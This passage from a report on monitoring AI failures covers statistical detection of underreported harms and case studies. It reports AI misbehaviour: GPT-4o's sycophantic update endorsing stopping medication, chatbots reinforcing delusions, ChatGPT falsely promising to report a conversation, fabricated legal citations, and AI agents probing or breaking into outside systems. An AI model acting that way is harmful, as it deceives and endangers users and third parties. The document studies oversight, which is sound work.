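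Reporters can see that their reports lead to action. By September 2017, NASA had issued more than 6,350 alerts, about one for every 230 reports. AOPA credits NASA's reporting system with the sterile cockpit rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

The effect of encouragement alone tends to fade. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a campaign at a children's hospital that greatly increased reports of drug reactions, but a year later reporting had returned to its original level. The aviation scheme has lasted for decades, perhaps because the immunity it offers is permanent. But that immunity protects individuals, and giving doctors something similar would not reassure a hospital worried about its relations with a supplier.

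### When no reports arrive

A hospital that has never reported a failure of its AI model may still have had many. If its staff report 6 per cent of failures, in line with the median for drug reactions, ten failures will produce no reports about 54 per cent of the time. If they report 2 per cent, ten failures will produce no reports 82 per cent of the time, and even 50 failures will produce none more than a third of the time.

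These figures assume that every failure is equally likely to be reported, independently of the others. In practice a few people do most of the reporting, like the physician in San Francisco who wrote 151 comments on an AI scribe. Reports from a hospital may stop because one of these people has changed jobs.

Silence is more informative when it comes from people who report other problems. If a hospital reports nothing about its AI model, that is some evidence that the model has no obvious faults, but only if the hospital regularly reports other problems, such as faulty pumps and catheters. Even then, silence is weak evidence about failures that staff cannot see. Similarly, the lack of public complaints to NHTSA about Waymo cars and school buses did not mean that the cars were stopping for the buses.

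A regulator that sends investigators only where complaints are most common will keep neglecting the places that report least. It should reserve some checks for randomly chosen silent hospitals or cities and look for failures in their records. The Swiss hospitals seemed to have few drug reactions until researchers read the notes and produced more reports than the hospitals would normally have sent in ten years.

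## What can be inferred from reports: the statistics

A lack of reports from one hospital is only weak evidence that an AI model is working well, because staff may report only a few per cent of failures. If a hundred hospitals use the same model and send their reports to one place, the combined reports can reveal a problem even when the reporting rate is very low.

### Why pooling matters

Suppose a model fails once in every 10,000 uses and staff report 1 per cent of its failures, so that on average they send one report per million uses. A hospital that uses the model 50,000 times will have about five failures, but only a 5 per cent chance of sending even one report. A hundred such hospitals will together use the model 5 million times and have about 500 failures. On average they will send five reports, and the chance that they send at least one is over 99 per cent.

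Hospitals working separately are unlikely to find the pattern. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the hundred will receive two or more reports. If one person receives all the reports, there is an 88 per cent chance that they will have at least three to compare.

This calculation assumes that failures happen independently and at the same rate everywhere, and that all staff are equally likely to report them. It also assumes that every report reaches the same office, names the right product and describes the failure clearly enough for someone to match it with the others, though real reports often do not. If the fault affects only children, and children account for 5 per cent of uses, the expected number of reports drops from five to 0.25, and the chance of receiving at least one drops to 22 per cent. If ten hospitals report a tenth of their failures and the other ninety report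 none, the expected total is still five, but a fault confined to the ninety will produce no reports.

In vaccine safety, a few pooled reports have been enough to prompt action. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the United States suspended its first rotavirus vaccine less than a year after introducing it, because of 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of an infant's bowel slides into the next and blocks it. *Hospital-based, prospective, multicentre surveillance to determine the incidence of intussusception in children* puts the number of vaccinated infants at more than 600,000 and cites risk estimates from 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 32,000. A doctor who vaccinated 100 infants therefore had at most about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a case caused by the vaccine.

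The 15 reports did not prove that the vaccine was at fault, since unvaccinated infants get the condition too. Even at the lowest rate the second paper cites, from Brazil, about eight in 600,000 infants would develop it in any two weeks without the vaccine. Confirming the increased risk took a national study that compared affected infants with others. Officials also knew what to look for, because a few cases had occurred in the trials, though too few to be statistically significant. The reporting database already had a search term for the condition.

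### Who sends more than their share of reports

Pooled reports can also show that a system fails some people more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If children are 20 per cent of the patients whose X-rays a model reads, but 42 per cent of the reports concern them, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.1.

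There are two possible explanations. The model may fail more often on children, or staff may be more likely to report a failure when the patient is a child. To tell these apart, the researchers define a *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports divided by the number of real failures. If 1,000 failures lead to 10 reports, the ratio is 0.01. Mistaken reports count too, so people who often complain about correct results will have a high ratio.

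The main result takes only a few steps. For any group, the number of reports per patient equals the number of failures per patient multiplied by the number of reports per failure. Dividing the figures for children by the figures for all patients gives

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the failure rate for children divided by the average failure rate. Relative reporting is the report-to-incidence ratio for children divided by the average ratio. The left-hand side is reports per child divided by reports per patient, which equals children's share of reports divided by their share of patients.

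Nobody knows the relative reporting exactly, but a regulator may be willing to set an upper limit on it. If children are over-represented by a factor of at least β, and their relative reporting is at most b, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β = 2.1 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.68, so the model fails on children at least 68 per cent more often than on the average patient. But if staff might be 2.5 times as ready to report a child's case, the minimum falls to 0.84. The reports are then compatible with the model failing slightly less often on children than on the average patient, so they cannot show whether children are at greater risk.

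The average includes the children, so comparing them with it understates the gap between children and adults. If children are a fifth of the patients and have a relative risk of 1.68, the adults' relative risk must be about 0.83, so the model fails about twice as often on children as on adults.

The weak point is b, because it cannot be estimated from the reports. People report damaged trees about three times as fast in some parts of New York as in others, so a limit of 1.25 may be far too low. A hospital could estimate b by having radiologists reread a random sample of scans from children and adults and checking what share of the failures in each group had been reported.

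The method also misses faults that affect everyone equally. If an update makes a chatbot flatter all its users to the same degree, complaints will rise but no group's share of them will change.

### Checking the reports as they arrive

A regulator will want to spot an over-represented group early, so it will check the figures each time a report comes in. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. If a test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm with one look, the risk rises to about 14 per cent with five looks as the data accumulate, and to about 25 per cent with twenty. Someone who keeps checking will eventually see the count cross the threshold by chance.

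Dai and colleagues get round this with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a particular group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly β times its share of users. After each report, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (x − β × s)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, s is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

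If a group makes up 10 per cent of users, β is 2 and the bet is 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4 and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20 per cent of the reports, the gains and losses balance on average. If it sends 40 per cent, the gambler's wealth typically grows by about 7 per cent per report.

A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning $1 into $10. If the chance were higher, anyone could play until they had $10, then stop, and make a profit on average, which a fair game does not allow. This limit is called Ville's inequality. A regulator that raises the alarm when the gambler reaches $10 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, however often it checks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that tests of this kind let people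 stop or continue whenever they like. In the simplest case, they are equivalent to a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

In the full version, the gambler adjusts the bet after every report, betting more if the group keeps turning up. Each group has its own gambler, so with 29 groups and a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, at least one false alarm becomes quite likely. The researchers therefore divide the permitted risk by the number of groups (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold from $10 to $290. In the example above, the gambler needs about 32 reports to reach $10 and only about 79 to reach $290, because the gambler's wealth grows by multiplication.

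### Heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues ran the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in the US vaccine reporting system. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set the overall risk of a false alarm at 10 per cent and used β = 2. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until 5 April, after 80 reports.

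According to *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), the US advisory committee on immunisation reviewed the risk on 23 June. By 11 June the system had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis. The test would therefore have flagged the risk three months earlier, with about a twentieth of the reports.

That lead is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose myocarditis in hindsight. They suggest that doctors' accounts of individual cases in early 2021 could have drawn a regulator's attention to it. Without such a hint, the regulator would have had to test many conditions at once. Testing 1,000 conditions in 29 groups would raise the threshold to $290,000 and increase the wait from 79 reports to about 176 in the earlier example. Besides spotting the pattern, officials had to verify cases. Doctors at the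 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to examine 484 patients' records and had confirmed 323 cases by the time of the report.

The researchers set β at 2 by assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the rate at which the whole population sends reports of any kind. If that is right, the alarm would have shown that some people in the flagged group really did have myocarditis after vaccination. Even then, it would not have shown that the vaccine caused the illness. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people anyway, as Gargano and colleagues point out, so they could be over-represented among the reports even if the vaccine were harmless.

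The timing gave better evidence about the cause. Most cases followed the second dose, typically within a few days. In a separate system based on health records, the risk was higher in the week after a dose than three to six weeks after the second dose. Because the United States had counted its vaccinations, officials could also calculate rates. Among males aged 12 to 29, there were 40.6 reported cases per million second doses, compared with 2.4 among older males. The committee used these rates to weigh the cases of myocarditis against the illness that the vaccine prevented, and concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risks.

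### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The vaccine data cannot show how well the test works when reports are misleading, because nobody knows how readily each group reported. Dai and colleagues also used records of mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019, which show who was refused and how large their debts were. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

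The complaints had to be simulated. In the most favourable pattern, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, and 10 per cent of those who were struggling financially did. The least favourable pattern reversed these figures, so the people the lender had reason to refuse were the most likely to complain. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings of the complaints.

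| Who complains most | β | Reports before first alarm | Relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| All refused applicants equally | 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Refused applicants who are struggling | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 |
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
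| Refused applicants who are struggling | 1.8 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test did well even with poor reports. Members of the groups it flagged actually suffered unjustified refusals at least 65 per cent more often than average. But the alarm came soonest when the complaints were most misleading, so a quick alarm does not indicate a severe problem. Requiring stronger over-representation made the test far slower. In one of the 100 runs with the most favourable pattern and β = 1.8, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

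The formula did not guarantee this success. In the least favourable pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so with β = 1.2 the guaranteed minimum relative risk was only 0.44. The test probably did better than this minimum because lenders also refused financially healthy applicants more often in the groups they refused more often overall. A faster test, which relies on an approximation, did worse. With β = 1.6 and the least favourable pattern, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

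Real applicants would complain much less often than these simulated ones. If everyone were 50 times less likely to complain, the test would need the same number of complaints, but 50 times as many applications to produce them.

### From groups of people to software versions

Groups can be defined by characteristics other than age or race. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping people by the batch of medicine they received, so that the test could find a badly made batch. They do not apply the test to hospitals or software versions, but it should work for those too, because the algebra does not depend on what defines a group. If version 8 of a model reads 30 per cent of the scans and accounts for 63 per cent of the reports, it is over-represented by a factor of 2.1, and the same limits follow.

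The test would probably work better for versions than for hospitals, because when the same staff use two versions, they are likely to report failures of both about equally readily, which keeps b close to 1. Reporting habits vary widely between people, as the doctors' comments on San Francisco's AI scribe showed. A hospital with one diligent reporter could easily send ten times its share of reports, and with b = 10 almost any over-representation would be uninformative.

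Comparing versions could also reveal a fault that affects all users equally, if the older version doesn't have it. The comparison works best while both versions are in use. If everyone receives an update on the same day, any rise in complaints could come from novelty or publicity. A developer that first installed the update at a randomly chosen half of its hospitals would get a much clearer answer at little extra cost.

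### Estimating what two channels missed

The methods so far compare groups or versions, but they do not reveal how many failures went unreported. If two complaint channels cover the same failures, the overlap between them can provide an estimate. Imagine that a hospital's incident log records 40 failures of a model in a year, the developer's support desk records 30, and 12 appear in both. The support desk heard about 12 of the 40 failures in the log, or 30 per cent. If it also heard about 30 per cent of all failures, its 30 reports imply that there were about 100. In general,

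total failures = (number in first channel × number in second channel) ÷ number in both

which here is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the channels recorded 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 reached neither.

The estimate is rough because there are so few failures. A small-sample version of the formula, used in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, gives a total of 97 failures, and the usual 95 per cent interval is about 65 to 129.

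Petersen, a Danish biologist, used this method in the 1890s to count plaice in a fjord. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) checked it against deaths at work in Norway in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. Between 2000 and 2003, the labour inspectorate had registered 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both. The formula gives a total of 246, which is 32 more than the 214 different deaths in the two registers. The researchers then searched two more registers and found exactly 32 deaths that the first two had missed. The match was partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with a different register gave 265, and all four registers may have missed some deaths.

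The method assumes that a failure recorded by one channel is no more likely than any other to be recorded by the second. Complaint channels often violate this assumption because they record the same obvious failures. Suppose a hospital has 200 failures, 50 obvious and 150 subtle. The incident log records 30 obvious failures and 10 subtle ones, and the support desk records 20 obvious and 10 subtle ones. If the channels are independent within each type, about 12 obvious failures and perhaps one subtle failure will appear in both. The totals are again 40 in the log, 30 at the desk and 12 or 13 in both, so the formula again gives about 100, half the true number. A hospital with only 100 failures could produce the same totals, so the totals don't reveal the error.

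Public databases of AI incidents are likely to have this problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that incidents are most likely to be included if they are dramatic, clearly involve AI and harm vocal, English-speaking people with resources. Two databases that both favor such incidents will overlap heavily, which makes it look as if they have missed few incidents. The problem is worse when one source gets its reports from the other. Waymo's count of school-bus citations probably came largely from the Austin district's own cameras, so comparing it with the district's list would reveal almost nothing about the passes that both missed.

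The estimate is too high when a case that appears in one channel is less likely to appear in the other. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, two such sources gave an estimate of 958 breast cancer cases, compared with about 803 after researchers corrected for this dependence. With AI, the same error could happen if doctors who have complained to the developer see no reason to tell the hospital as well. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because researchers cannot tell from two alone whether they depend on each other.

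Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded the logs, so that some actions were missing from the logs. A separate ledger gave the true number of actions. The main estimate was made by comparing the logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. Its 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if 23 runs set aside for technical problems count as misses.

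Comparing two of the logs worked in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same outages had removed the same actions from both logs, so the estimated number of actions was too low by an average of 54, out of roughly 330 per run. By analogy, a hospital with an incident log would gain more from rereading a random sample of scans than from opening a second hotline, which would receive reports from the same people about the same obvious failures.

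Theodoro also found that the method needs accurate matching. In simulations of one kind of work, intervals contained the true number 95 per cent of the time when records had exact identifiers, but only 40 per cent when the software matched actions by their effects. Complaints are harder to match than logs, and about a third of the AI device reports in MAUDE omit the date of the event. If the hospital recognised only six of its 12 shared failures, it would estimate 200 failures instead of 100.

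### What is missing for AI

Reports about AI rarely include the information these calculations require, most obviously an exposure count. Like MAUDE, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, has no exposure count. It also gives each event one record, regardless of the number of victims.

Social media posts have the same limitation. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and found that posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot became more frequent from May 2024. People post about what strikes them as new or upsetting, so the trend could reflect more attachment or a greater willingness to discuss it. OpenAI has reported that 1.9 per cent of messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues, but a single figure does not show whether such use was growing. Comparing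 the posts with monthly usage data would help to separate the two explanations.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends collecting such data directly from the organisations that use the systems. The test for over-represented groups needs only percentages, so a developer that considers its usage figures commercially sensitive could publish each version's share of use without revealing the total.

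Reports also need to identify the version of the system. Someone who complains about a chatbot may know the product's name but not which update produced the answer. The complaint form could record the version automatically if the developer runs the form or agrees to supply the information, but an outside organisation that collects complaints by email cannot do this.

Frequent updates are a further difficulty because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. If a test needs 60 reports to flag a fault, and the developer replaces each version after 20 reports, the test will never have enough reports from one version. Combining reports from several versions solves this only if the fault persists through the updates. The basic form of the test also assumes that the mix of reports stays the same over time. Dai and colleagues say that this assumption can be relaxed, but in their later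 paper on aggregated reporting they describe extending such tests beyond a single hypothesis as an open technical problem.

That later paper also warns of people manipulating the system and of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. The betting test is vulnerable to false reports. In the earlier example, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4, so 17 false reports in a row would raise it from $1 to above the $290 threshold.

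Some tests already tolerate a certain amount of false data. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) describes one that stays valid if no more than a fixed share of the data is corrupt, but an attacker can exceed that share by sending a burst of false reports. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study public rankings of AI models, which depend on users' votes. One forged vote can multiply the gambler's wealth only by a limited amount, so they can calculate how many forged votes a conclusion could withstand. When they replayed 1.8 million real votes, a few hundred rigged ones were enough to make standard methods certify false rankings. With their method, rankings of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes.

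If the size of the bet is fixed, Khosravi and Huo's arithmetic also applies to complaints, which they do not discuss. A regulator that wanted its alarm to stay reliable despite ten forged reports would wait to raise it until the gambler had about $8,400 instead of $290. In the example, that takes about 127 reports instead of 79, which is a reasonable delay unless the failure is very dangerous.

A higher threshold does not protect against false reports meant to hide a problem. Every report from outside the group multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.9, so between three and four invented complaints from other users cancel one genuine complaint from the group. The regulator could check a random sample of complaints against the developer's logs to catch false ones, but only if the developer keeps the logs and hands them over.

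## General-purpose AI: what outsiders have caught so far

Outsiders have caught a number of failures in general-purpose AI, mostly through channels that existed for other purposes, such as social media, courts and hospitals. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI system and combines them. Drivers whose cars brake for no reason can complain to NHTSA, but there is no obvious equivalent for people whose chatbots give them dangerous advice.

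### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, whereas Waymo took about two months to correct its school-bus defect.

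OpenAI says it relied on internal signals as well as user feedback, so users may not deserve all the credit. But VentureBeat (2025) described widespread public reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, as well as concern among AI experts and former executives. Some users posted answers from ordinary conversations, while others gave the chatbot absurd prompts to see what it would praise. Anyone who doubted a post could try a similar prompt in seconds. It was also easy to trace the problem to a change in the product, because everyone was using the same one and it had changed within a day or two.

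Before release, OpenAI ran the update on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results with users.

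Those results were misleading because people often enjoy being agreed with. The update also included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the flattery worse. The rating buttons are a kind of complaint channel, but a user who is pleased with advice to stop taking his medication will click thumbs-up. When people posted such answers online, others could see the danger even if the user who received them liked them.

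Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to hold back models with behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good, and to announce small updates. It had not announced this one, although OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users.

### Delusions in long conversations

On 13 March 2025, six weeks before the update, a woman in Salt Lake City complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She said that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication, and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. The April update cannot have caused the behaviour she described, so withdrawing the update cannot have fixed it.

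OpenAI took much longer to respond to reports of this kind. In early August 2025 it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, and later that month it said that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In October, seven months after the complaint from Salt Lake City, it described a new version that it had developed with advice from more than 170 clinicians.

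Part of the reason is that these failures are hard to reproduce. Anyone could demonstrate the flattery in a single exchange, but a delusion may develop over hundreds of messages, each of which influences the next answer. Over three weeks in 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe with ChatGPT's encouragement that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he described the idea to Google's Gemini in a new conversation, it replied that such a discovery was extremely unlikely. A tester who gave ChatGPT only Brooks's last question might also have got a sensible answer.

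Brooks at least had a complete transcript, which he gave to the *New York Times*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed it and found that ChatGPT had promised Brooks it would report their conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. When Brooks contacted the company himself, he got several automated replies before he reached a person.

OpenAI also had no earlier version that it knew to be free of the problem. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

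The FTC's records contain little evidence of how common such cases are. *WIRED* requested every complaint that mentioned ChatGPT and in October 2025 reported receiving 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. NHTSA receives more complaints than that on an average day. Most of the ChatGPT complaints were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, and seven alleged delusions, paranoia or similar harm.

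OpenAI estimated the same month that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so this is not a count of failures. But with so many vulnerable users, seven complaints in two and a half years are almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT makes them worse.

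In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The order did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The complaints about delusions may have had little to do with the order, since it focused on young people.

### What doctors have found

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide bought online. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Once he had improved, he told the doctors that he got the idea after asking ChatGPT what could replace chloride.

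The doctors never saw his conversation. From the dates, they thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they entered the question into GPT-3.5. Its answer suggested bromide and mentioned that the context mattered, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a doctor presumably would have asked. This makes the man's story believable but does not establish what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI had removed both models from ChatGPT by the time the report appeared in August 2025.

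Doctors caught this case because bromide poisoning is now very rare and a blood test can confirm it. If a chatbot advised thousands of people to eat a little too much ordinary salt, some would develop high blood pressure, and their doctors would have no reason to ask about chatbots.

Psychiatrists have reported other cases. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *"You're Not Crazy"*, describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs but still could not be sure how much the chatbot had contributed to this belief, because she had also been short of sleep and was taking stimulants.

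Individual cases cannot show how often this happens. Søren Østergaard and other psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, often by reinforcing delusions. The search could find chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it and the clinician wrote it down, so the true number is probably higher. But the search did not depend on anyone submitting a report, and another hospital could repeat it each year.

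### Invented citations in court

Courts have caught far more chatbot failures than doctors have. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on material AI had made up, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It contained 2,334 cases in late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details.

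The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that the opposing lawyers and the court questioned the citations. The two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Courts are unusually good at catching invented citations because the other side has an incentive to check, and anyone can look up whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. A judge can demand an explanation and punish whoever signed the document. The judge's decision is usually public, so one researcher could collect thousands of them without help from a regulator or an AI company. Scientific papers have also contained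 invented references, but no opposing lawyer reads them, and Fortune (2026) reported that experts are no less likely to be fooled.

Courts probably do worse at catching subtler errors, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether AI models could spot deliberate changes to genuine citations. The models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors when the citation was changed to a different case, but 37 to 61 per cent when only the page number within a court opinion was wrong. A wrong page is a smaller mistake, but an opponent with limited time may also check only that a case exists.

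The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may not be real, because decisions take time to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise.

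Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database, because it is unknown how many court documents people write with AI or how many invented citations both the opponent and the judge miss.

It is also a poor guide to which AI systems are at fault. In October, the legal data company Vaquill analysed the 587 American entries that involved lawyers and found that 466 of them (79 per cent) listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was named most often, but that may be because lawyers use it most. Courts have little reason to find out which tool was used, because the person who signs a document is responsible for it whatever software they used.

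It is sometimes unclear whether anyone used AI. On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. The court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident. By contrast, Matthew Lee, a barrister who maintains a British collection, warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases, and that being on the list does not prove that a person used AI.

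Most of the people caught were representing themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count and 64 per cent of Lee's. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) explains that these litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. The court's check protects their opponents, but by the time it catches an invented case, the person who trusted the chatbot may already be in trouble.

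None of this requires the developer to do anything. Courts fine lawyers and dismiss claims, but they do not report the errors to OpenAI. To find out which products are unreliable, someone has to test them directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one such test, which found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering.

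### Breach notices in Japan

Some of the harm from general-purpose AI falls on people who never used it, such as the customers of a company that criminals hack using AI. The company is then an affected institution, and in Japan it must report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026.

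The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the monthly figures. There were 166 reports in April, 163 in May and 185 in June, and the number then rose each month to 303 in September. October's reports averaged 52 a day, five times September's rate. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year.

Not all of these were separate attacks. If a company stores its data with a contractor, both may report the same breach, and an attack on one cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers. Publicity may also have increased reporting. A minister warned the public about the leaks on 6 October, and on 9 October the government told businesses to check their web systems, which may have led some to discover older breaches. Daily figures would show whether the rise began before the warnings. But the commission's figures also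 miss some attacks, because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026). South Korea has also had more than twice as many breach reports this year as last (유, *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*, 2026).

The evidence that AI was involved is indirect, and the commission's figures do not record it. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office concluded in late October that the attackers had very probably used AI, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). It said the attackers had searched public websites exhaustively for weaknesses, broken in, and stolen personal data in a fairly short time. Experts from three security firms had already said that AI misuse was harder to deny than to accept, according to 井上's *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (2026).

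The attackers probably used AI, since so many businesses suffered similar attacks at once. But criminals have long used ordinary software to scan websites automatically, so the pattern alone does not prove that AI was involved, let alone which model. A hacked company can see from its records what the intruder did, but not whether AI wrote the commands. If the attackers used a commercial chatbot, its developer could search for their accounts, but no developer would have any record of a downloadable model run on the attackers' own computers.

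The same difficulty arises when nobody intended an attack. Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems, reported that AI agents had probed public websites of the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives for weaknesses. According to 三村 (2026), *AIエージェントが米教育省・カナダ政府サイトへSQLインジェクションを試行*, nobody had confirmed a break-in or established whether the agents were OpenAI's. In other incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents did get into outside systems, and Reuters reported in December that the companies had disclosed this themselves.

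### Why chatbots are harder to monitor than cars

Most uses of a chatbot have no clear standard for what counts as a failure. An invented citation is an exception, as clearly wrong as a car driving past a stopped school bus. But encouraging someone to leave a steady job and start a business may be good support for one person and terrible advice for another. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discouraged sycophancy long before the April update, yet the users who tried that update liked it. A regulator that received complaints about a chatbot's advice would often have to decide first whether anything had gone wrong.

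Outsiders also struggle to identify the system involved. Text from a chatbot carries no identifier once someone has copied it into a court document or acted on it, and a school may buy a tutoring app without knowing which company's model it runs on. The model behind a familiar name also keeps changing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, each combining many smaller changes. A doctor who sees a patient months after the patient talked to a chatbot is unlikely to be able to test the same version.

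Conversations with chatbots are also private, and other people may realise that something is wrong before the user does. The man who ate bromide, for example, thought he was improving his diet. Relatives may notice a change in someone's behaviour without knowing what the chatbot said. When users do share a transcript, it is better evidence than most car owners can provide, because it records every word.

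Finally, the harm is scattered across institutions. If ChatGPT's answer about chloride had led 20 people to poison themselves, they would probably have gone to 20 different hospitals. Charlotin could combine court decisions because they are public, but outsiders can't do the same with medical notes or school files. OpenAI could search its conversations for similar advice about bromide, but only if it knew to look. That might depend on a doctor at one of those hospitals asking the patient about chatbots and then telling the company.

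## Rules and proposals for bringing local reports into AI oversight

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models report certain serious incidents. These laws do much less for people outside the companies, such as a doctor who wants to tell someone who can fix a chatbot that its advice harmed a patient. They would also cover few of the failures that schools, cities and hospitals have caught so far.

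### The EU's AI Act

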